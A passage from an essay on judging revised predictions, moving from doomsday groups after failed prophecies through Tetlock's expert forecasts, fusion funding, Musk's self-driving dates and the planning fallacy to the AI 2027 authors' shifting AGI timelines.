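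Students who argued against their own view did shift their opinions compared with those who wrote about something else. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that this tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Another explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise may find some of them convincing. The students who argued against their own view also reported feeling more conflicted than the control group. Yet among those whom the researchers had reminded of their freedom, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy. If they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort, one would expect them to be more favourable. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the result, the team added that small samples are common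 throughout dissonance research.

The replication makes it harder to defend the 1956 story by citing laboratory experiments. But none of these students had made a major sacrifice for a prophecy, such as selling a house, so the replication can't show what committed believers do when a date passes. To learn that, we need evidence from other groups.

### Groups that were wrong more than once

Hardyck and Braden made the first serious attempt to repeat the finding, in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal group in the United States whose members spent 42 days in underground shelters awaiting a nuclear disaster. The group seemed to meet the conditions in the book, but its members did not go looking for converts. Kelly writes that lasting conviction did not follow either. This claim goes further than Hardyck and Braden's study, in which those who stayed to the end came out saying that God had been testing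 them. The study is therefore better evidence against the claim about recruiting than against the claim about belief.

Other groups and preachers went on to further dates. Their explanations differ a good deal.

| Source | Dates | What leaders or followers said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| William Miller's followers, United States | The year to March 1844, then 22 October 1844 | After the first lapse, that the Bible allowed for a delay. After the second, some said that the date was right but marked an event in heaven. |
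| Jehovah's Witnesses | 1914, 1925 and 1975, among others | Christ had begun to rule invisibly in 1914. After 1975, leaders first blamed members for expecting too much, then accepted some of the blame. |
| A breakaway Baha'i group in Montana | 29 April 1980, with others later | Among other things, that the prophecy had come true in a spiritual sense. |
| Harold Camping, United States | September 1994, 21 May 2011, 21 October 2011 | After 1994, that he had not finished his study of the Bible. After May 2011, that the judgment was invisible. After October, that he had been wrong. |
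| Joshua Mhlakela, South Africa | 23 or 24 September 2025, then early October | That the first date belonged to an older calendar. |

Miller was a farmer and Baptist preacher with tens of thousands of followers. Most of them left the movement after October 1844, and Miller himself admitted that he had got the date wrong, though he expected Christ's return until he died in 1849. A small minority decided that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven on the predicted day. They later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members and, as an organised church, has never set another date. Its success shows, as is often pointed out, that a movement can thrive after a failed prophecy, but this movement had stopped making predictions that could be disproved when a date passed.

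Two studies that Kelly cites suggest that failed dates harmed the Jehovah's Witnesses. Zygmunt (1970) reviewed the movement's earlier dates and found that recruiting fell after failures. Singelenberg (1989) found similar damage among Dutch Witnesses after 1975. The movement later recovered and has grown to around nine million members, so a historian who looks only at its current size will miss these losses.

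Singelenberg's title includes the phrase "It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff", which is how a loyal member might describe the departures. Departures can also make a group look more convinced than it is. Suppose six members are 90% sure of the group's teaching and four are 40% sure, for an average of 70%. A predicted date passes, everyone becomes ten points less sure, and the four doubters leave. The remaining six are each 80% sure, so the average has risen by ten points even though everyone has lost some faith. An observer who surveys the group before and after will report that failure strengthened belief. Tracking the same people throughout, including those who leave, avoids this error.

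In *When the Bombs Drop* (1983), Balch and colleagues studied the Montana group, whose leader, Leland Jensen, had predicted a nuclear war. Kelly reports their finding that the failure left the group smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. The group nevertheless survived, and its leaders kept setting dates into the 1990s. Small groups can evidently keep postponing a prediction for years while shrinking, and an outsider who sees only the announcements won't notice that members have left.

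Camping's confidence grew after his first failure. He titled his book about the 1994 date *1994?*, with a question mark, but he allowed no doubt about May 2011. A forecaster who misses once should normally become less sure of the method, unless something important has improved it. The Journalist's Resource reports that the uneventful day in May was devastating for his followers, many of whom had sold possessions and given months to the cause. He gave up after October, and in early 2012 he called his attempt to name the day sinful and said he would not look for another. Donations to his network, Family Radio, fell sharply, and it sold some of its stations.

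Mhlakela's prediction shows how hard it can be to count believers. He said in an online interview that Jesus had told him the date of the Rapture, when Christians are supposed to rise to heaven, and the clip spread widely on TikTok. He had no organisation with a membership list, and although some people who shared the prediction believed it, a great many were joking. Nobody has good figures for how many people believed it before the date or still did afterwards.

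### Paying people before or after the end

A follower may repeat a date without quite believing it. Shortly before Camping's predicted date of 21 May 2011, the economist Ned Augenblick and three colleagues tested his followers' belief by offering them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, after the date had passed. They offered the same choices to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but had no date for it.

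Money that arrives after the Rapture is useless to someone who has gone to heaven. If *p* is the follower's probability that life will go on as usual, the later payment is worth *p* × $500, ignoring ordinary impatience. Taking $5 instead makes sense only if *p* is below 1%. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5 even when the alternative was $500. The Adventists wanted only a few dollars extra to wait, so impatience or distrust of the economists is unlikely to explain the difference.

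The sample was small, and some followers may have wanted to look faithful in front of a stranger, but $495 is a lot to give up for that. The followers seem to have been more than 99% confident in the date, and it was wrong. Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a date is right. Their sincerity also makes it unwise to assume that people who predict catastrophes are lying.

We would learn much less by making the same offer to a forecaster who uses moderate probabilities. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that money would be worthless in four weeks would take any later payment above $7.14 over $5 now, because 70% of $7.14 is $5. Plenty of people want that much just for waiting. When the forecast concerns the next decade, the payment has to come years later, and impatience affects the choice far more than the forecast does. A long series of stated probabilities is usually a better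 guide to what such a forecaster thinks.

### Whether groups usually survive

Until recently, most scholars of new religions thought that groups generally outlive a failed prophecy. Melton argued in 1985 that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". He reasoned that outsiders focus on the prediction because it is the part they can check, but a group also has rituals, friendships and a system of teaching. Believers can reinterpret the prediction from within that system. In a 1999 review, Dawson was more cautious about the Martin case, partly because so many of the people present were researchers, but he agreed that many groups survive.

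In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. He says that the literature overstates survival because groups that lasted are easier to find and study than groups that vanished, a problem known as survivorship bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups whose prophecies fail, 70 dissolve within a year and 30 survive. Decades later, scholars find 24 of the survivors, which have buildings and archives, but only seven of the dead groups. In their sample of 31 groups, 77% survived, although the true figure is 30%.

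Kelly also rechecked the individual cases, including Melton's five examples of survival. By Kelly's account, two of these groups broke up immediately, one lost much of its membership, and nobody can establish what became of a fourth. Dawson counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although it was defunct according to his own source. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. These factual errors weaken the older view more than the general point about bias does, because correcting for bias requires guessing about groups that nobody has found.

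One way to avoid this bias is to look only at studies that began before the predicted date, when nobody knew whether the group would last. Observers were already with Martin's group in 1954, and it collapsed. The Pentecostals came out of their shelters with at least some of their faith. The Montana group continued in a reduced form. Three groups are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but nothing about them suggests that a failed prophecy makes a group stronger.

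Kelly makes a strong case against the claim that groups usually survive a failed prophecy, but it is less certain that the failures caused the groups to close. He quotes the historian Greg Eghigian, who says that local flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s "quickly came and went", some within months, because of quarrels over personalities and rank. If half of such clubs would have closed within a year anyway, a failed prophecy can't explain every closure that followed one. Kelly's conclusion needs a comparison with the closure rate among similar groups that had made no prediction.

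He also finds that groups do better when their prophecy rests on a source that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when it comes from a leader's personal revelation. The cases here fit that finding. Miller's followers could decide that he had misread the book of Daniel and still trust the book, while Martin's followers had no source other than Martin herself.

### From believers to forecasters

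Comparing a forecaster to a doomsday group confuses how followers behave with whether a prediction is right. The studies of religious groups measured how many members stayed, how hard they recruited and how firmly they believed. None of them scored a probabilistic forecast, because the prophets did not make any. The size of a following doesn't show whether a prediction is right, since a movement with nine million members may have been wrong about every date it set, and a forecaster who has lost every supporter may turn out to be right. A critic who wants to show that a date is wrong needs evidence about whatever the date depends on, such as oil fields or computers.

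The stated level of confidence matters as well. Camping's followers behaved as if they were more than 99% certain of the date, whereas even a good forecaster's median dates pass without the event half the time. Anyone who calls an AI forecaster "just like Camping" after a missed date should first check whether the forecaster gave a near-certain date or a median. Some secular forecasters have also claimed near certainty, as Deffeyes did with his 99%.

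A prophet also has few honest reasons to change a date, because he rarely gets new evidence. Camping had the same Bible in October 2011 as in May. A forecaster who relies on production figures and test results keeps getting new data, so he may have learned something between one date and the next. The comparison with religion can't show whether he did, so that has to be checked against the record.

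If a prediction that everyone will die came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any surviving historian will find that all such predictions have failed. That perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the prophets described here can't use this excuse. Martin's flood would have left plenty of witnesses on other continents, and the Rapture is supposed to leave most people behind.

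Forecasters can face the same social pressures as believers. A forecaster's reputation, job and friendships can all depend on an event coming soon, and a critic who has spent twenty years saying it won't can be under similar pressure. After the corrections of 2024 and 2025, there isn't good evidence that these pressures regularly make people believe more strongly when they turn out to be wrong. There is better evidence that people under such pressure find an explanation quickly, sometimes overnight, and that doubters leave while the committed stay. A poll of the experts still working on a predicted event can therefore show rising confidence after a missed date because the doubters have left, as can happen in a shrinking congregation.

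The three psychologists may be the best secular example in this story. They predicted how Martin's group would behave, and if Kelly is right, the group did something else. They then published a book saying the prediction had come true. The commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out how well this fits their own theory. Another participant fairly replied that a few academics protecting their careers are not much like a crowd that keeps believing in a prophesied flood. Still, the psychologists persuaded a great many people, most of whom never checked the magazines.

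## Judging the reason given for a new date

Forecasters who change a date usually explain why. The explanation matters because one forecaster can change a date after learning something new, while another makes the same change only because the old date has arrived. Most explanations are one of seven kinds.

| Reason offered | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New outside evidence | A report shows AI speeding up research more than expected | Critics accept the measurement too |
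| A corrected input or model | A geologist raises the assumed total of oil | The new figure comes from data about oil, not from the need for a later date |
| A condition that was not met | A research programme did not get its money | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| Right but early | An earthquake comes years after the predicted window | The forecaster's theory explains the event better than chance does |
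| It happened unseen | Christ began to rule invisibly in 1914 | Something observable changed on that date |
| It was averted | Dorothy Martin's group spread enough light to cancel the flood | Harm occurred where nobody took the precaution |
| A redefined event | "Smarter than any person" becomes "superhuman at everything digital" | The forecaster counts the old prediction as a miss |

The claim that the event happened unseen is the worst of these reasons, because usually no observation could count against it. The others can all be honest. "Right but early" deserves more suspicion than it gets, since many events happen eventually whether or not the forecaster's theory is correct. The Parkfield earthquake eventually came, but that didn't vindicate the model behind the prediction. A forecaster who claims to have been merely early should be willing to name a date after which the prediction would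 count as wrong.

### Adjustments that predict something new

Rejecting every explanation that rescues a theory would be too strict. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists offer such explanations all the time. In his example, a follower of Newton who finds a planet straying from its calculated path doesn't give up gravity. He checks his other assumptions, and may propose an unknown planet whose pull would explain the error. That explanation rescues the theory, but astronomers can also test it by looking for the new planet where it should be.

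Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives his two conditions for a progressive programme. Each new version must predict something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of those new predictions must come true. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating. His main example was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that revolution would come first in the most industrial countries. Marxists explained both failures with hypotheses "cooked up after the event".

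Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction, the return of Halley's comet, included a postponement. Edmond Halley expected the comet around the end of 1758. In November of that year, before anyone had seen it, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would make its orbit 618 days longer than the previous one. He predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. The closest pass came on 13 March. Clairaut moved the date later, but he calculated the delay from known planets, stated a margin of error and published before the outcome.

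The test takes time to apply. Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to produce results, and he thought that a degenerating one could recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that if waiting is reasonable, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. This is a serious problem for judging theories in general, but less serious for dated predictions, because a forecaster can say in advance how long is too long, and readers can gradually lower their confidence while they wait.

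For a revised date, Lakatos's distinction and the earlier tests suggest five questions.

1. **Did the source say beforehand that this would move the date?** The AI Futures Project said early that later dates would bring more uncertainty, so it can appeal to that now. Nobody can foresee every surprise, so a "no" only weakens the reason.
2. **Does the reason imply anything else that someone can check?** If a shortage of computer chips delayed a project, its rivals should have had trouble buying chips too.
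3. **Did the method change?** Running the same method again after it has failed needs a special defence. Harold Camping took both of his 2011 dates from the same reading of the Bible.
4. **Did the stated uncertainty widen?** Someone who has just discovered that a task is harder than it looked should usually be less sure of the next date, unless the discovery also settled how hard it is.
5. **Has the source ever moved a date earlier?** News about a difficult project is sometimes good. If every piece of it leads to a later date, the forecaster has probably been starting too early each time. Three or four revisions are too few to be sure.

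### How experts explain their misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost twenty years, then asked about the ones that had failed. According to Collins, the usual question in *Expert Political Judgment* offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength, and the expert divided ten points among them. In a 1999 article, Tetlock reported that experts who had given an outcome a chance of 80% or more were right only 45% of the time.

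Few of the experts whose forecasts failed concluded that their view of the world was wrong. Some said the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had interfered. Others said the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that politics is too unpredictable for one miss to matter. A few said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating the danger was safer than underestimating it. Experts who had been confident and wrong relied on these defences most. Those who had been right seldom suggested they had only been lucky, though the same arguments would have applied to them.

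To measure how much the experts should have changed their minds, Tetlock had some of them commit themselves in advance. They gave the probability that their own view was correct, and the probability of each outcome if it was correct and if a rival view was. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory, under which a coup has a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the coup happens, confidence in the expert's own theory should fall to

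(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 44%.

That is a fall of 26 points. Collins reports that Tetlock's "foxes", people who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, moved about 59% of the prescribed amount when events surprised them. In this example, they would fall only to about 55%. The "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved much less.

Whole political camps can do the same. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals in the 1980s feared President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the country could not change at all. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Yet almost everyone later felt vindicated, and conservatives said their pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

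Tetlock did not conclude that such defences are always excuses. Some of his experts had expected Canada to break up, and they could fairly say that they had almost been right, because Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4% in October 1995. The vote count is independent evidence that the outcome was close. When an expert says "it nearly happened" without evidence like this, readers have to rely much more on the expert's word.

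### The fusion money that never came

Nuclear fusion has a reputation for always being decades away. American researchers often reply that the early dates depended on funding that never came, and the record supports them better than one might expect.

ERDA, the US energy research agency, set out several dates for a demonstration fusion power plant in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Each date depended on a level of funding, or "Logic". With moderately growing budgets (Logic II), the plant might run by about 2005. With "aggressive" funding (Logic III), the target was 1998, and with as much money as the programme could use, it was about 1990. At the lowest level (Logic I), ERDA warned that a practical system "might never be built". It added that others would decide the funding.

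Congress adopted the goal of a demonstration by 2000 in a 1980 law. President Carter signed the law just as the energy crisis was ending (Nuclear News, 2002). The table compares the plan with later budgets, in millions of 1978 dollars. The last column uses consumer prices to convert figures from OTA, a former research office of Congress. For 1982, it converts the amount requested, from Rowberg (2000), *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

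| Budget year | Needed for about 2005 | Needed for 1998 | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 310 (request) |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 260 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 215 |
| 1987 | 573 | 835 | 195 |

By 1986 the programme was getting less than half of what the 2005 date required and about a quarter of what the 1998 date required. After a further cut, its 1996 budget was $227 million, or about $95 million in 1978 dollars, a sixth of the amount planned under Logic II. Stephen Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* adds that the United States never built another major machine in the planned sequence after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the budgets are public, and ERDA published the condition before anyone knew whether Congress would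 meet it.

So the missed 1998 date is weak evidence against the plan, but it doesn't support the plan either, because money was only one of the conditions. Even under Logic III, ERDA's dates ranged from 1995 to 2005, depending on how the physics and engineering turned out. The Princeton machine, which was funded, was due to start in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in December 1982, and first burned its intended fuel mixture in 1993. We can't infer from one delayed machine how late a fully funded programme would have been, but it would probably have been late too.

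A lack of funding also becomes a weaker excuse each time a planner reuses it. In 1995 a review panel, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, looked at an energy department plan that needed an average of $645 million a year. The panel called this reasonable and desirable but unrealistic, and designed a cheaper programme at about $320 million a year. Congress gave the programme less than that too. After twenty years of such budgets, a planner who publishes a date that depends on generous funding should also publish the chance of getting it. If that chance is 20%, and a funded programme has an even chance of success by the date, the overall chance of success by then is 10%, plus any chance that the programme succeeds without the money. The same applies to dates for AGI that assume nobody slows the work down.

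Official sceptics had already given readers a more useful forecast. GAO (1979) told Congress not to look to fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems. Rowberg found that congressional reports in the early 1980s mentioned waits of 40 to 50 years.

### Elon Musk's self-driving cars

Musk stated few conditions when he gave dates for self-driving cars. He runs Tesla, which has sold a "Full Self-Driving" option since 2016, years before any of its cars could drive without supervision. He made these predictions in interviews, at company events and on calls with investors.

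| When he said it | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About two years later |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive themselves more reliably than people | End of 2021 |
| January 2022 | Full self-driving that is safer than a person | End of 2022 |
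| July 2023 | Self-driving better than a human driver | End of 2023 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California | 2025 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis very widespread in the United States | End of 2026 |

Every date before the last passed without the predicted event. These dates fall in six different years, and if we charitably treat them as medians for a single event, a calibrated forecaster would miss all six less than 2% of the time. The events do differ, and a million robotaxis is a prediction about business as well as technology, so a fair record needs several rows for each year. Even so, each version of the event failed to happen by its own deadline.

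Musk gave a good explanation in July 2021. He wrote that general self-driving required solving a large part of real-world AI and that he had not expected it to be so hard. Most engineers would agree. But six months later he gave another date less than a year away and said he would be shocked to miss it. If the problem was much harder than he had thought, his next date should have been further off or less certain. He was humbler in 2023, when he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving), but he still expected success by December.

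Tesla has made progress. It began a small paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it started some rides there without one. Musk's defenders can reasonably say that he was right about the direction, but that doesn't help someone who paid for the self-driving option in 2016 and has since sold the car.

He also had commercial reasons to name near dates, which help to sell the option and support the share price. Within two weeks of the robotaxi prediction of April 2019, Tesla raised more than $2 billion from investors. In 2022 Musk said that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically nothing. None of this proves that he didn't believe his dates. The best evidence of a gap between public and private views is a March 2021 memo by California's vehicle regulator, which records a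 Tesla engineer saying that a statement by Musk "does not match engineering reality". Someone inside the company therefore knew better, and Musk may have ignored him.

### Sincere dates that are still too early

People with nothing to sell also name dates that are too early. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students in 1994 when they would finish their final-year theses. The students gave realistic, best-case and worst-case estimates.

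| Estimate or outcome | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic estimate | 33.9 |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished their theses by the date they had called realistic, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate. In a later study, the same researchers asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% met those dates, respectively. The students were too optimistic even though they weren't trying to impress investors. The error went far beyond choosing an optimistic median, since more than half missed the date they were 99% sure of meeting.

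People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which is called the planning fallacy. When people thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how the work would go and rarely mentioned how long similar work had taken before. If they did remember an earlier delay, they tended to blame something unusual, such as a broken computer or an illness. Recalling past projects did little to improve their predictions unless the researchers made them connect those projects with the present one. Observers predicting someone else's finishing date didn't share the optimism.

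The reason given for each delay can be true. A computer may really have broken, for example, and nobody could have known that it would. But something goes wrong with most projects, and a forecaster can allow for that without knowing what it will be. Four delays with four different, true reasons are therefore better evidence of a bad method than any one of them seemed at the time. A reader should expect another delay even after accepting the latest reason as true.

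The correction is to look at how long similar projects took. For theses like these, multiplying a realistic estimate by 55.5 ÷ 33.9, or about 1.6, would have given the right average. That number can't be assumed to hold for AI or fusion, which have few finished projects to compare with. But the forecaster's own earlier dates can serve as a small comparison group, and Musk had several by 2021.

The planning fallacy also makes it hard to infer dishonesty from a row of missed dates, because a sincere optimist can miss as many as a salesman who knows his dates are too early. Either person's next date needs moving later, so the difference hardly affects what to do before then, though it matters a good deal for deciding whether to believe the person about other things.

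### When somebody may have prevented the event

People sometimes prevent a disaster by heeding a warning, which makes the forecaster look wrong even though the warning was useful. But this is also a very convenient explanation for a missed date. The date would also have passed without a disaster if the danger had been imaginary, so the lack of a disaster alone does little to show whether the precautions worked.

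Evidence that action prevented the disaster has to come from elsewhere. The forecaster should have said beforehand what would happen if nobody acted, and which action would prevent it. People must then have taken that action in time and on a large enough scale. The steps between the action and the disaster should have changed as the theory implies. Places that did little should have suffered more than places that did a lot, unless something else protected them. Martin's explanation for the cancelled flood fails the first condition, because she didn't say that spreading light could prevent the flood until after it had failed to come.

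The ozone layer is a strong case of a warning that helped prevent the damage it predicted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Scientists later measured the damage over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs. Concentrations of the main CFCs then stopped growing and began to fall, and the ozone layer has shown signs of recovery. We can't observe what would have happened if people had kept using CFCs, but the chemistry and the measurements support the claim that the limits worked, so it doesn't depend on the absence of a catastrophe.

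The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only scattered failures. The fault was real and could harm people. In Sheffield, a hospital system that had not been properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Yet countries that had started late and spent little, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers, or used software that others had already repaired. The repairs probably prevented a great many ordinary failures, but it is much less likely that they prevented the collapse that the gloomiest forecasters had predicted.

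A rough calculation shows how much such comparisons can matter. Suppose a forecaster says that any region without precautions had a 60% chance of disaster, but three regions took none and all were fine. If the forecaster is right and the regions are independent, the chance that all three would escape disaster was 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If there was no danger, that chance was 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 16 to 1 against the forecaster. The ratio would be much closer to 1 if all three regions had shared some other protection, such as repaired software from abroad.

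Often there are no such regions. In his Edge (2015) class on forecasting, Tetlock discusses the missing control groups in policy debates, where nobody can rerun history without the policy. A forecaster can partly make up for this by publishing two probabilities of the disaster at the start, one if people act and one if they don't. If people do act, only the first can be scored, and a reader should trust the second about as much as the forecaster's record on other questions justifies.

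## The AI 2027 authors' dates, 2018 to 2026

Few forecasters have documented their changes of mind about AGI as fully as the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its blog lists the dates Daniel Kokotajlo has given since 2018 and those his co-author Eli Lifland has given since 2021, often with the original wording. Most of the movement in the group's record has been towards earlier dates, although it got a reputation for postponing. Its latest forecast, from November 2026, is close to the year in the scenario's title.

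### Two authors and three milestones

The table gives median dates for AGI, which the AI Futures Project reconstructed up to January 2026. The group now defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
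| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

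The oldest rows are uncertain. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the group guesses that this implies a median of about 2070. The 2050 figure comes from a similar guess. In November 2020 he was predicting a "point of no return", which is a different event from AGI, so part of that twenty-year jump may come from the change in what he was predicting. The April 2026 dates are the January dates minus the "about 1.5 years" that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

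During 2026 the group also published dates for two earlier milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| When stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
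| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Mixing milestones would distort how far these forecasts appear to have moved. Comparing Kokotajlo's January date for AGI with his August date for the Automated Coder gives a move of three years, but his date for the Automated Coder had moved by about two.

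In August, Lifland put the Automated Coder in January 2030. By November, he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. His forecast had moved at least two years earlier in under three months, and the change was bigger than the dates suggest because the second milestone was harder.

The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. In August the group admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing things down, and that some authors had assumed they did not. From then on, every date was for progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a small part of the change in dates in 2026 could come from the clearer definition. The condition also matters for scoring, because the forecasters are calling for a pause, and if they get one, nobody will be able to say whether 2027 was right.

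### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted date for an AI catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The new forecast was that fully autonomous coding would likely arrive in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and that superintelligence would arrive in 2034.

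The comparison set an old modal year against new medians, and it also used Lifland's dates instead of Kokotajlo's. The model's website let visitors choose the settings but defaulted to Lifland's, which gave dates years later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. Lifland's displayed date wasn't strictly a median, because the website calculated it by setting every input to its middle value. Running the model many times with varying inputs can give a noticeably different median.

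Kokotajlo and Lifland really had postponed their AGI dates. Since the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. The *Examiner* also reported that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's dates had been later than 2027 all along. A patient reader could have worked out roughly what had happened from the article, but not from its headline.

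The AI Futures Project published a correction and made Kokotajlo's settings the default, while conceding that its own presentation had contributed to the confusion.

That concession is fair, and the problem dates from the launch. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. He said they kept the date because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. A post on Astral Codex Ten, another co-author's blog, gave the same reason at the time. A footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the authors' medians as "somewhat longer" than the story but did not give the lead author's median, which was 2028.

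Marcus treated the year in the title as the prediction and declared it "officially" postponed. He complained that Washington and the popular podcasts had taken the scenario seriously while airing little dissent. He also wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was only just true, since Kokotajlo's median was about 2030.

### Slopes and runs

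None of the median dates in the record has passed yet, so for now only the revisions can be tested. The earliest is early 2027, from Kokotajlo's February 2024 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI within about three years. On other occasions he gave mid-2027.

Extending a line through these dates can give almost any answer, depending on where the line starts and stops. In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, which is also the group's convention. Kokotajlo's November 2026 median is assumed to be around the end of 2027, the middle of the team's range.

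| Period | Kokotajlo's AGI date moved | Years of movement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to January 2026 | From 2070 to December 2030 | −5 |
| December 2022 to January 2026 | From mid-2027 to December 2030 | 1.1 |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | From mid-2027 to December 2030 | 3.5 |
| January to April 2026 | From December 2030 to mid-2029 | −6 |
| December 2022 to November 2026 | From mid-2027 to about the end of 2027 | 0.1 |

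In the year to January 2026, the predicted date moved more than three years later. If that trend had continued, the date would never have arrived. Three months later, the date was moving earlier. Over the four years since the end of 2022, it has hardly changed.

Kokotajlo's date moved 3.5 years later in 2025, and waiting explains only part of that. A quiet year moves the median one year later under a constant hazard rate, and about two years later under the heavy-tailed forecast used earlier. But his date stayed at 2027 throughout 2023 and 2024, when waiting alone would have moved it later. Over all three years, it moved an average of 1.1 years per year, close to what a constant hazard rate would produce if nothing happened. We can't tell from the dates alone whether he went two years without adjusting and then caught up, or whether good news in 2023 and 2024 cancelled out the waiting and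 2025 brought bad news.

The direction of the moves is more informative. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times up to the end of 2022, later four times during 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times since. His eleven moves include only two changes of direction. If each move were equally likely to go either way, regardless of the previous move, two or fewer changes would happen about 5% of the time. Lifland moved his date earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier three times. On the same assumption, two or fewer changes in ten moves would happen about 9% of the time.

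This looks more like slow updating than a habit of postponing, because a habitual postponer wouldn't produce two long runs of earlier dates. But the evidence is thin. Leaving out the "point of no return" row and the trivial move from "2030" to "December 2030" raises the 5% to about 14%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also share much of the same news and arguments, so Lifland's record adds little to Kokotajlo's. Even a sound median moves later in quiet periods, so the run of later dates in 2025 is less suspicious than the runs of earlier dates before and after it.

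The group's August forecast will at least be easier to judge over the next few years, because it gives a range of dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for the Automated Coder.

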